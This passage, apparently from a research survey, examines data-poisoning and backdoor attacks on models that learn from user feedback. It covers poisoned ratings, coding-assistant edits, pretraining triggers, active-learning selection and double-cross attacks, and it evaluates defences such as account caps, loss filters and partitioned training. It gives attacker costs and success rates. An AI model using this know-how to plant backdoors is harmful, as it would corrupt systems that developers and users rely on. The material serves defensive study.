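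The effect was also far smaller with DPO. Hillel and colleagues call it comparable to that with KTO, but 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to 51 or 65%. Their wording could also mean a rise of 11 percentage points, which would still be a much smaller effect. The attack therefore depends heavily on the training method, though it is not limited to one.

These experiments did not poison a production system. Hillel and colleagues tested only whether GPT-5 would choose at random, and did not train it. For the smaller models, they built poisoned records from prepared statements to imitate a user's log, instead of running the whole attack through a working feedback button. They acknowledge that they couldn't test the safeguards commercial developers may have. Hundreds of requests from one account to choose between two statements would also look unusual.

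Some developers don't train directly on ratings. Nie and colleagues, who developed Meta's character chatbots, found that models trained to predict thumbs-ups were too easy to game, so they used the predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies. An attacker would first have to change the predictions, and even then the other scores could outweigh them. But OpenAI did use a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, so users' clicks can affect how a widely used model is trained.

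### Editing a coding assistant's suggestions

Coding assistants can give attackers more control, because users edit the suggested code and some companies that build these assistants train on the edited version. An attacker can then write the output the model learns from as well as the input.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, tested this on a code-completion system they had built from open-source components around CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters. They divided a public collection of Python code into five parts and trained the model on each in turn, as if it were a new batch of user corrections. They then planted three backdoors: using an outdated and insecure encryption protocol, advertising a rival plotting library, and installing a malicious package whose name differed from the real one by one letter.

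With 9 poisoned samples among about 85,000 in the last batch, the model produced the insecure protocol in 68.6% of cases when the trigger was present, the advertisement in 20.5% and the malicious package in 28.7%. With ten times as many poisoned samples, all three rates were about 94% or higher.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues poisoned only the first batch to test whether the backdoors survive later training on clean data. The table gives the success rate immediately after the poisoned batch and after four more clean batches.

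| Backdoor | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure protocol | 79.0% → 0% | 98.7% → 2.9% | 99.9% → 95.8% |
| Advertisement | 21.5% → 0% | 90.8% → 0.3% | 100% → 31.0% |
| Malicious package | 32.0% → 0% | 98.9% → 0.1% | 99.7% → 91.8% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the backdoors cannot persist under continued training. The results support this for the two smaller doses, but with 1% poisoned data, two of the three backdoors remained almost fully effective. An attacker can also repeat the injection. At the lowest dose, poisoning the fifth batch as well brought the success rates back to 19–67%.

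Regular updates help attackers learn about the system too. Before the main attack, Sun and colleagues submitted harmless random sentences in different forms, waited for the next update, and checked which ones the model had learned. They found that the system rejected code with syntax errors but accepted comments.

The researchers estimate that an attacker would need about ten accounts for every 100,000 users who share their data, if each fake account gave as much feedback as a real one. At $100 a year for a paid assistant, ten accounts would cost about $1,000. The attacker would need fewer accounts if each gave more feedback. The researchers used public code in place of real corrections and, for ethical reasons, did not attack any commercial assistant. CodeGen was also tiny by current standards, and a commercial developer might use only a small part of its users' edits for training.

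Some AI systems store feedback as text and consult it later, without changing the model's weights. If users share this memory, one user's poisoned entry can affect the others. Sun and colleagues tested a replica of Jigsaw, a coding assistant that adds similar past corrections to its prompts. The replica accepted 88 of 94 malicious corrections, but they succeeded on only 0.6 to 8.8% of test requests, depending on the attack. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studied software that turns feedback into written rules for an agent and keeps a new rule only if it improves results on a set of validation examples. Poisoned feedback repeatedly produced a malicious rule, but the rule never passed when the validation examples were clean. The software adopted it when 5, 10 or 20% of the validation examples were also poisoned. People can at least read and delete a written rule more easily than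 a change in a model's weights.

### Poisoning with prompts alone

Users might still influence training if the developer ignored their ratings and edits and used only their prompts. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied training in which a model answers users' prompts and a reward model scores the answers. An attacker looks for prompts that mention a chosen name and lead to toxic answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Training on these prompts then rewards the model for toxic answers when the name appears.

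The attacker doesn't need to know which models the developer uses. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, a small public language model, and a public classifier of offensive language to search for suitable prompts. One version of the attack selected prompts from existing text. The other added an automatically optimised prefix that made the model likely to repeat a toxic sentence in the prompt. Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten accounts could supply 1% of the prompts, based on the average number of prompts per user in an earlier OpenAI dataset.

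The table shows the results of the second version on Llama-2-7B, with a political figure's name as the trigger. Higher scores mean more toxic answers.

| Poisoned prompts | Toxicity without the name | Toxicity with the name |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| 1% | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.139 | 0.217 |

At the 1% dose, toxicity more than tripled when the name was present and stayed low otherwise. But the smallest dose had the largest effect, and higher doses did not lead to a steady increase, which suggests that chance differences between training runs account for some of the result. The table also lacks a version of Llama trained on clean prompts. In another experiment, a much smaller model trained only on clean prompts had toxicity scores of 0.222 with the name and 0.125 without it, so a gap of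 that size can arise without an attack.

Chen and colleagues conclude that covert attacks on models trained on users' prompts are feasible and "potentially inevitable". Their experiments are better evidence that the attacks are feasible than that they are inevitable. The reward models were fairly simple classifiers of toxicity or sentiment. The attack works only if the reward model fails to detect toxic answers, so a better reward model would leave fewer prompts to exploit.

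### Whether numbers or shares matter

A large amount of honest feedback may not dilute the effect of a few malicious records. If an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, attacks would become harder as datasets grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web.

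Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the training data.

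Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage closer to learning from feedback. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

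One likely explanation is that most clean data has nothing to say about the behaviour the attacker wants. Suppose m malicious ratings favour a false answer to a question, and h equally influential honest ratings favour the correct one. A model that simply matches the ratings gives the false answer a probability of

m / (m + h).

The formula doesn't include ratings on other subjects, so adding millions of unrelated examples doesn't change the result. If nobody else's data contains the trigger, h is still 0. But if 900 honest users rate answers to the same question, 100 malicious ratings give the false answer a probability of only 10%.

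Some evidence suggests that the pattern also holds for user ratings. Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and their 100 poisoned examples remained effective among 10,000 clean ones. They suggest that the clean feedback could not cancel the attack because most of it was unrelated. But their clean data was a general-purpose collection, so the experiment did not test whether feedback from users who knew that the financial news was false would counter the attack.

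Poisoning a model through ratings may be harder than Souly and colleagues' attack. Their attackers could write whatever text they liked, whereas people who rate a chatbot have to work with its own replies. If the ratings first train a reward model, the attack also has to survive a second round of training. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* studied a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request, and found this kind of backdoor "significantly harder to plant" with common techniques. Chen and colleagues report that earlier attacks on this kind of training often needed to poison up to 10% of the data for the best results.

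Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, as it did in the coding-assistant experiments. A developer who keeps training on honest feedback may therefore remove some backdoors by accident, but an attacker with an active account can put them back. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that usually follows.

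A fixed number of malicious ratings is thus most likely to be enough when the target is a rare phrase or an obscure subject. On a popular subject, honest users may outvote the attacker if they notice the falsehood and rate it. The total amount of feedback is a poor measure of this risk, because a system with a billion ratings may have only a handful on the subject under attack.

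## How attackers exploit the choice of examples to label

A poisoned example can do harm only if the developer trains on it. Active learning leaves most of the data unlabelled, which makes it harder for an attacker to get a poisoned example into the training set. But the selection rule favours examples for which the model's predictions are uncertain, so an attacker who can create such examples can get them chosen.

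Suppose a company has a pool of 100,000 unlabelled emails, including 100 that an attacker planted, and pays for 1,000 labels. If it picks emails at random, on average one planted email gets a label, and there is a 37% chance that none does. If the planted emails are the 100 that the company's model is least certain about, uncertainty sampling picks all of them. They then make up 10% of the labelled data instead of about 0.1%.

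The attacker gains a factor of at most N/M, where N is the pool size and M is the number of labels. Here the factor is 100. The danger is therefore greatest when labels are scarce, which is also when developers have the most reason to use active learning. The planted emails also take up 100 labels that the company could have used for real emails.

### Wrong labels and correct ones

Some attacks rely on wrong labels. If honest people mislabel 30% of borderline emails, as in the earlier example, an attacker who plants 100 such emails gets about 30 wrong labels. If the filter asks recipients to label uncertain emails, a spammer with fake accounts can do more damage by giving the wrong label every time.

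In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the inputs, but every label is correct. Suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to photographs of dogs. People label them as dogs, and the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a dog. The attacker can then add the same pattern to a photograph of a cat so that the model classifies it as a dog. Checking the labels doesn't reveal this backdoor.

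### An early attack and the case for mixed selection

Security systems particularly need active learning because attackers keep changing their methods, so classifiers need fresh labels. Brad Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) warned in *Adversarial Active Learning* that active learning also creates new weaknesses. In their attack, the attacker adds examples near the classifier's current decision boundary, choosing those that would reduce its accuracy most.

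David Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, found several unrealistic assumptions in this attack. The attacker had to know the true distribution of the data and the exact state of the classifier after every new label. The attack also assumed that the labeller may get the planted examples wrong, which the 2014 paper did not state clearly.

David Miller and colleagues then tested an attack with correct labels on a classifier that separates two groups with a straight boundary. Each round had three steps:

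1. The attacker takes the available examples and shifts copies of them onto the current boundary, where the classifier is least certain.
2. The attacker estimates how much each copy would improve the classifier and adds the least useful one to the pool.
3. The learner selects one example from the pool, gets its label and retrains.

On artificial data with two features, the attack raised the error rate for about the first 15 labels, but the classifier then recovered. Once the boundary is nearly right, correctly labelled examples on it help to refine it. The attack delayed learning for much longer on images of handwritten fives and sixes, which have 784 pixels. Some of the planted images looked like a five on top of a six. A classifier trained on all the data supplied the labels in place of a person, so the experiment does not show how people would have labelled these images, which they might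 have rejected as neither digit.

The proposed defence mixes selection rules. With probability p, the learner picks either the example with the greatest expected benefit or a random one. Otherwise, it picks the one it is most uncertain about. Under attack, accuracy improved as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Selecting only by expected benefit worked well at first but led to a worse final classifier, partly because it picked too many examples from one class.

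David Miller and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy or learning speed from mixing. But pure uncertainty sampling was the best rule on the digits when there was no attack, so mixing probably reduces accuracy or learning speed slightly. Calculating the expected benefit also takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to consider how each possible label for each example would change the classifier. With 190 unlabelled examples and two classes, choosing a single example can require up to 380 updated classifiers. For a large model, random selection is the more practical method to mix in.

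Mixing helps in this experiment because the attacker adds only one example for each one the learner selects. It would barely help the company with 100,000 emails. If the company picked 500 emails at random and 500 by uncertainty, all 100 planted emails could still be among the 500 most uncertain. To limit the planted emails to about ten, it would have to choose only about ten emails by uncertainty and give up nearly all the benefit of active learning.

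### Spending the whole budget on planted images

Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, showed that planted examples can take up an entire labelling budget. They attacked a common design for small datasets, in which a large public network f converts each image into a list of numbers called features, and the developer trains only a small classifier on these features. For each image x, the attacker looks for noise δ that minimises

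‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖.

The first term brings the image's features close to a fixed target μ, and the second keeps the noise faint. Because μ is the same for every image, pictures of birds, horses and dogs end up with nearly the same features. People still label them correctly as different animals, but the classifier cannot separate them. Its predictions for these images stay uncertain, so the selection rule keeps choosing them.

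The researchers trained a classifier on 20 normal examples, then let it select 500 more from a pool that included 500 planted ones. They used two image datasets and one of spoken commands. The simplest classifier selected all 500 planted examples in every dataset. Random selection would have picked between 1.3% and 12.6% of them. On one image dataset, the simplest classifier's accuracy was 35%, compared with 86% without the attack. A classifier with one more layer selected 86% of the planted images in that dataset, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 70%.

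The developer paid for 500 labels and still got a poor classifier, but this may be partly because labels were wasted rather than because the planted images did damage. In the worst case, the classifier had only its original 20 normal examples to learn from, and Müller and Böttinger don't report how well it would have done with those alone.

The attacker needs to know which public network the developer uses, but not the selection rule or the classifier. Retraining the public network together with the classifier removed the effect completely, but it takes many more labels than a developer has at the start.

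### Double-cross attacks

*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) presents a backdoor attack designed to get past both the selection rule and human labellers. For example, an attacker targeting a model that screens adverts uploads harmless ones with a faint pattern that makes the model uncertain. The system therefore sends them to reviewers, who rightly mark them as acceptable. After retraining, the model associates the pattern with acceptable adverts, and the attacker adds it to adverts that break the rules.

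The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights. In one version of the attack, the attacker sees the model's probabilities for each category and can tell which patterns make its predictions uncertain. In the other, the attacker sees only the model's final answer and treats a wrong answer as a sign of uncertainty. But designing the pattern took up to about 520,000 queries, which a company might notice.

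In the main experiments, which used over a million photographs, the retrained model gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 90% of images with the pattern. Planted images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. On two datasets of smaller images, where the attacker saw only the model's final answers, the attack's success rates averaged 68% and 48%.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tested selection and labelling on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial machine-learning platform, using their own model so that no customers were affected. They submitted 1,000 images, 210 of them with the pattern. All 210 met the platform's default criterion for human labelling, and paid workers gave them the label the attacker wanted in 98.1% of cases. The workers labelled 99.1% of the normal images correctly. This is good evidence that ordinary labelling does not stop the attack, although the researchers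 did not repeat the retraining step on the platform.

Filtering out unusual images is an awkward defence because active learning often needs them. Sending fewer examples to people to label doesn't remove the risk either. SageMaker also trained on the model's own labels for images it was confident about, so an attacker could craft images to make the model confident instead of uncertain. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, manipulated models that learn mainly from unlabelled data by planting examples equal to 0.1% of the dataset.

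### How much selection adds to a backdoor

An attack can succeed under uncertainty sampling even if the selection rule contributes little to its success. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, measured the rule's effect by comparing three uncertainty-based rules with random selection. Their attack, ALA, adds a trigger to images of the target class and then repeatedly alters the images, keeping the versions the model is least certain about. They tested it on three image datasets with two triggers, a faint wave and a less visible local change, and poisoned 0.5% or 1% of the pool.

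The table shows results with 1% of the pool poisoned and 10% labeled. "Least confidence" picks the images whose top prediction is least probable. The success rate is how often the model assigned test images with the trigger to the attacker's category. Each dataset has ten categories, so a rate of about 10% means the trigger had no effect.

| Images and trigger | Planted images selected, least confidence | Success, random selection | Success, least confidence |
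|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, wave | 82% | 20% | 52% |
| Clothing, wave | 76% | 22% | 35% |
| House numbers, wave | 89% | 84% | 94% |
| Everyday objects, local change | 78% | 12% | 35% |
| Clothing, local change | 65% | 13% | 24% |
| House numbers, local change | 69% | 10% | 10% |

Random selection picked only about 10% of the planted images, so the attack made them roughly seven to nine times as likely to be labeled, but its success rate at most tripled. The highest success rate, 94%, is the least informative about the selection rule, because the same trigger reached 84% with random selection. With the other trigger on house numbers, the learner selected 69% of the planted images but did not learn the backdoor at all, so selection matters only if the model can learn the trigger.

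ALA also requires access to the model's weights. When Zhi and colleagues designed the images on one model and used them against another, the images were selected, and the attack succeeded, about as often as with random selection. One model may be confident about images on which another, equally accurate model is uncertain. An outsider would therefore need the model itself, a public component of it (as in Müller and Böttinger's attack), or enough queries to learn which images it is uncertain about.

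### Comparisons between responses

All these results come from laboratory tests on simple data, images or sound. None of the tests involved an attack on a product in use, and only the SageMaker test used a commercial platform and independent human labellers.

Researchers have proposed similar selection rules for preference tuning. *CoAct* (2026) describes one rule that picks the prompts with the most uncertain responses and another that picks the response pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50–50. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses the next pair using running estimates of response quality and the uncertainty of those estimates.

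An attacker could try to write prompts that lead to such pairs, but would face two obstacles that the image attacks avoid. The model writes the responses, so the attacker can't put a trigger directly into one. The attacker also has to predict what a private model will be unsure about. If paid labellers compare the responses honestly, the attack may mainly waste their time. The risk is greater if the system asks the person who wrote the prompt to compare the responses, because the attacker then influences which pair is chosen and also labels it.

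Such a label may be hard to recognize as dishonest. The limit that Luo and colleagues proved means that if people are evenly divided over two responses, no method can identify a flipped preference from a single vote better than guessing. A false vote does little harm in that case, but it does more when the model is uncertain and people would agree on which response is better. Asking a second person would then probably expose it.

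No published work appears to test an attack on the choice of comparisons itself. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, studies an attacker who can flip labels in a fixed dataset but cannot add new comparisons. Attacks on other kinds of selection suggest that this one is worth testing. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues studied systems that select fine-tuning data for quality. These systems removed many openly harmful examples, but the researchers could make poisoned examples that were still selected.

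Developers may lose little by selecting examples at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared uncertainty-based and random selection of comparisons for modern language models, and found random selection hard to beat. If uncertainty-based selection improves a model only slightly, it is hard to justify giving an attacker up to 100 times as many labelled examples.

### Cases sent for review

Many systems handle easy cases automatically and send uncertain ones to a person or a stronger model. An attacker can then influence what reviewers see by submitting cases the system will be uncertain about. If a team can review 1,000 cases a day and an attacker submits 900 that rank as the most uncertain, the team can review only 100 cases from everyone else.

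*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks on systems that divide cases between a model and several experts. Small changes to an input can send it to an unsuitable expert or to one the attacker has chosen. For example, a specialist paid per case could profit if an accomplice redirected cases to them. The model and the experts stay fixed in these experiments, so they show that an attacker can manipulate the routing but don't test whether the resulting decisions would corrupt a later version of the model.

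That further risk arises when the reviewers' decisions become training data. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that sends uncertain comparisons to a stronger language model and uses its judgements as rewards in training. An attacker would still need the judge to make a mistake or approve an input with a hidden trigger. The paper proposes, as a natural extension, adding the judgements to the reward model's training data, which would complete the active-learning loop. The judge's mistakes could then affect how the reward model scores later responses that never go to the judge.

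## Limiting what malicious users can change

A developer can defend against malicious users when users submit feedback, when software selects the training data, during training, and after a release has gone wrong. It is safest to assume that the attacker knows about each defence, because anyone with an account can first probe a system with harmless samples, as Sun and colleagues did with their coding assistant.

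### Limits per account

Suppose a chatbot collects 100,000 ratings in a month, and one attacker submits 10,000 of them by giving 200 ratings from each of 50 accounts. If the developer counts at most five ratings per account, the attacker's share falls from 10% to about 0.3%, or 250 ratings, as long as honest users stay within the cap.

The cap is less effective than the fall from 10% to 0.3% makes it look. A few hundred coordinated examples can be enough to poison a model, and Hillel and colleagues found that the effect survives dilution by honest feedback. An attacker who wants 200 upvotes for one false statement now needs forty accounts instead of one, so the cap's value depends on how much the other thirty-nine cost.

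There is little public evidence on what fake accounts cost. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete "synthetic identities", which can pass the "know your customer" checks that banks use, sell for as little as $200 on dark-web marketplaces. Forty would therefore cost at least $8,000. But few chatbots require that much proof of identity, and where an email address is enough, an account is presumably far cheaper. Counting only paying customers' ratings also raises the price, but it excludes the ratings of everyone who uses the free version. At $100 a year, the figure Sun and colleagues used for a coding assistant, forty paid accounts would cost $4,000.

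Capping ratings per subject would restrict the attacker more than capping the total. If only each account's first rating on a question counted, the fifty accounts would supply 50 ratings on the target instead of 250. Honest users would lose little, since they seldom rate the same question five times. However, software would have to recognise when two differently worded prompts are about the same thing, and an attacker who knows the rule will vary the wording.

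### Filtering the feedback

Filters remove suspicious examples from the feedback that remains. An outlier filter removes examples that look unlike the others. A high-loss filter trains a model briefly and removes the examples the model predicts worst. This should work because honest examples mostly agree with each other, so the model learns them before the malicious ones.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested this defence against their own attack. They planted 100 mislabelled examples in a training set of about 5,000 to make a 3-billion-parameter language model treat any text that mentions "James Bond" as positive. They also tested two ways of making the model learn less from its data.

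| Defence | Negative texts misread as positive | Fall in validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two epochs instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |

The filter removed half of the poisoned examples, along with roughly five honest examples for each poisoned one. This result depended on Wan and colleagues measuring the losses after two epochs. After six, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and catching half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training set. With a model that had not yet trained on the data, the figure was 22.4%. The researchers could compare these options because they knew which examples they had planted, which a developer under attack would not know.

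Stopping training early protected against the attack better than filtering did, because the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the ordinary ones. It probably also learns rare but legitimate patterns slowly.

An attacker can evade a high-loss filter by using examples that the model already predicts well. In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the model itself writes the false statement, so the example probably wouldn't have an unusual loss. Wan and colleagues also built an attack with correct labels, and 100 examples still made the model misclassify 55.6% of the negative texts, but the filtering test used only poisoned examples with wrong labels.

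Another filter measures the data's effect on the model instead of the data's appearance. The developer trains the model with and without a batch of new feedback, compares the two versions on a trusted set, and rejects the batch if accuracy falls. This should catch an attack that makes a spam filter worse in general. It won't catch a backdoor unless the trusted set contains the trigger. The James Bond attack, for example, left accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. An attacker can also spread 250 ratings over a hundred batches, so that the two or three in each batch have no measurable effect.

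The trusted set also has to be protected from users. The software that turned feedback into written rules adopted a malicious rule only when some of its validation examples were poisoned. A developer who updates the trusted set with recent user feedback gives an attacker a way to corrupt the test.

### Judging users instead of examples

People who lie in one rating often lie in others, and a filter can use this. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark in which users submit messages and label each as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. Half the users were honest "helpers" and half were "trolls".

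Like confident learning, their filters check each label against the prediction of a model trained on other examples. One filter removes each example whose label disagrees with the prediction. Another removes everything from a user whose labels disagree too often. A third removes the worst users and then the suspicious examples from the rest. The table shows the error rates of the final classifier against three kinds of troll. The last row gives the error rates with perfect knowledge of which examples to remove.

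| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who flip 80% of labels | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who post only unsafe messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Users and examples | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Combining the two filters worked best against the first two kinds of troll. No method worked against the users in the last column, whom Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls". They wrote unsafe messages without obvious swear words, and the training data had no correct labels for messages of that kind. The failure is still hard to explain, because removing whole users took out 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and nobody else's, yet produced the worst classifier in the table.

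The researchers also tested a softer user-based score on 527 messages from users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. It identified poor messages better than a filter that assessed each message alone. This supports the general idea, but the test covered the quality of what people wrote, not dishonest ratings.

Suppose a filter drops any account that disagrees with the model on more than 40% of its ratings. An attacker who knows this will mix false ratings with honest ones. A cap on ratings per account limits this tactic because the honest ratings count toward the cap. With a cap of five, each account can submit only two false ratings without being dropped, so fifty accounts can supply 100 false ratings instead of the 250 they could supply without the filter.

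The cap also gives the filter less evidence about honest users. If an honest user has a 20% chance of disagreeing with the model on any one rating, the filter will drop about 6% of honest users who give five ratings, but only 1% of those who give twenty. A developer could reduce this problem by judging each account on all its ratings but training on only five of them.

### Partitioned training

Partitioned training limits how much anyone can change, so it doesn't depend on guessing who is malicious, as filtering does. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group based only on that example, so adding or removing one example affects only one model and at most one vote.

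For user feedback, it makes sense to put all of a user's ratings in the same group, so that an account with 200 ratings still affects only one model. Suppose 50 such models vote 35 to 15 that a message is spam. Each corrupted model can switch one vote, which reduces the lead by two. Nine malicious users can bring the vote to 26 to 24 but cannot reverse it. A tenth could produce a tie, so whether the guarantee covers nine or ten users depends on how the system breaks ties.

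This holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, the data and the assignment of users to groups, but only if the attacker has at most nine accounts. If the system assigns accounts at random, an attacker with fifty of them will reach about 32 of the 50 groups, more than enough to reverse this vote. A system that uses partitioning therefore still needs a way to make accounts hard to obtain in large numbers.

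With more groups, the system can tolerate more attackers, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the predictions against more than 500 inserted or deleted images for handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, and against nine for small colour photographs.

It may be impossible to do much better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. With 100,000 ratings and a model that needs 2,000, that is on the order of 50. Training a separate model on each of fifty groups of 2,000 ratings would tolerate about 25 if the models all agreed. Developers may still be able to prove a stronger guarantee for the same groups by calculating it more precisely. *Exact Certification of Neural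 Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about each model beyond its vote to show that a few robust models can give stronger guarantees against flipped labels than many small groups.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to language models, which vote on each token in turn. They split a public collection of human preferences into 20 groups and used DPO to tune three small models on each. When they poisoned 10% of the data to promote a chosen name, such as Tesla, voting lowered the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons with a single model. In the worst case, the rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%.

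No guarantee covers that result. With 20 models, even a unanimous vote is certain to withstand only nine changed examples, and an attacker who controls 10% of the data could reach every group. Even against nine changed examples, simple voting could guarantee the first token of the response for only 10 to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. One possible reason for the improvement is that each model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and the number of such examples tends to matter more than their share. If so, some of the benefit came from training on less data rather than from voting.

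Voting also multiplies the computation needed for every answer. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models to choose software tools for an agent. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to make the agent choose a particular wrong tool. But running the models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require the same amount of computation.

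### Predictions that are guaranteed to be correct

Partitioned training guarantees that an attacker could not have changed a prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. For example, an attacker cannot change the output of a filter that marks every email as legitimate, but that filter misses all spam. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) defines a stronger guarantee. Its learner gives a number η with each prediction. The prediction is certain to be correct if the attacker changed no more than a share η of the training data and the true rule belongs to a class that the developer specified in advance.

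Suppose a spam filter learns from 1,000 labelled emails, and the developer knows that the true rule is of a certain type, such as a weighted score with a threshold. The true rule fits all of the original labels, so if an attacker changed at most 20 emails, the true rule disagrees with at most 20 of the current labels. The learner can consider every rule of this type that disagrees with at most 20 labels. If all of these rules classify a new message as spam, the message must be spam, because the true rule is among them.

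To calculate η, the learner finds the best-fitting rule that gives the opposite answer. If that rule disagrees with 50 of the 1,000 labels, the prediction is safe against 49 changed emails, and η is 4.9%. If it disagrees with none, the learner cannot give a guarantee and should abstain. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give this guarantee for a larger set of messages.

An attacker who knows the method can make it abstain but cannot make it confidently wrong. Changing the right training emails makes an opposing rule fit better, which lowers η. If a spam filter sends uncertain messages to a person, an attacker can use this to waste the reviewers' time. The researchers also extend the method to active learning, where an attacker can concentrate every change on the examples that the learner asks people to label.

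The assumption about the true rule makes this method impractical for chatbots. A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, so for nearly every input, some network that fits the data would give the opposite answer, and the learner would abstain. Balcan and colleagues also treat the case where no rule fits perfectly, but the guarantee is weaker because the attacker can then cause a mistake if every low-error rule makes the same mistake.

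### Attackers who adapt to each update

The guarantees for partitioned training apply to a fixed dataset. In online learning, an attacker can watch how the model changes and choose the next example accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate a limit on the damage such an attacker can do. They assume that at each step, there is a fixed probability ε that the new example comes from an attacker who knows the model's exact weights and its whole history.

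The limit comes from a simple observation about long runs. Let θ be the model's weights, θ′ the weights after the next update, z the attacker's example and ℓ(θ) the harm done by a model with weights θ. Choose any function λ(θ). Once the process has settled into a steady pattern, the rises and falls of λ cancel out on average, so adding the expected change in λ to the harm doesn't alter the long-run average. That average therefore cannot exceed

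the largest value, over all θ and z, of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ).

This holds for every λ, so the task is to find one that makes the limit low. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, for which a computer can solve the problem efficiently. They then choose training settings, such as the learning rate, that balance ordinary performance against the guaranteed limit.

They tested the method on pairs of image categories with 1 to 5% of the examples poisoned, and none of their simulated attacks exceeded the calculated limit. They also applied it to a reward model, using HelpSteer, a public dataset of people's ratings of how helpful and correct responses are. The limits allowed them to identify poor training settings that left the model vulnerable.

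But this reward model was very simple. An existing language model, BERT, turned each prompt and response into a list of numbers x. The reward was the weighted sum θ·x, and training changed only the weights θ. The reward models behind current chatbots are usually large neural networks, and Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. The limit also depends on ε, which a developer cannot observe directly. Restrictions on accounts would help keep ε small.

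### Defences for preference data

Several recent defences focus on the comparisons used in preference tuning. *SAFER* (2025) breaks a reward model's internal activity into features, then looks for suspicious comparisons by checking which ones affect the safety-related features. It also describes earlier attacks that got past conventional defences by flipping only 0.3% of preference labels.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, try to limit the damage from flipped labels without identifying which labels were flipped. They study a simplified form of DPO in which each response is a fixed list of features, and training only adjusts the weight on each feature. Flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by exactly βv, whatever the model's current weights, where β is DPO's constant and v is the difference between the two responses'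 features. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, and a softer version gives those pairs less weight.

The researchers flipped 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. They call this a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They then used KL divergence, which is 0 if the two are identical, to compare the resulting model's choices with those of a model trained on the correct labels. When the attack flipped the pairs that could do the most damage, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to the ideal case for the defence, because attacker and defender rank the pairs by the same measure.

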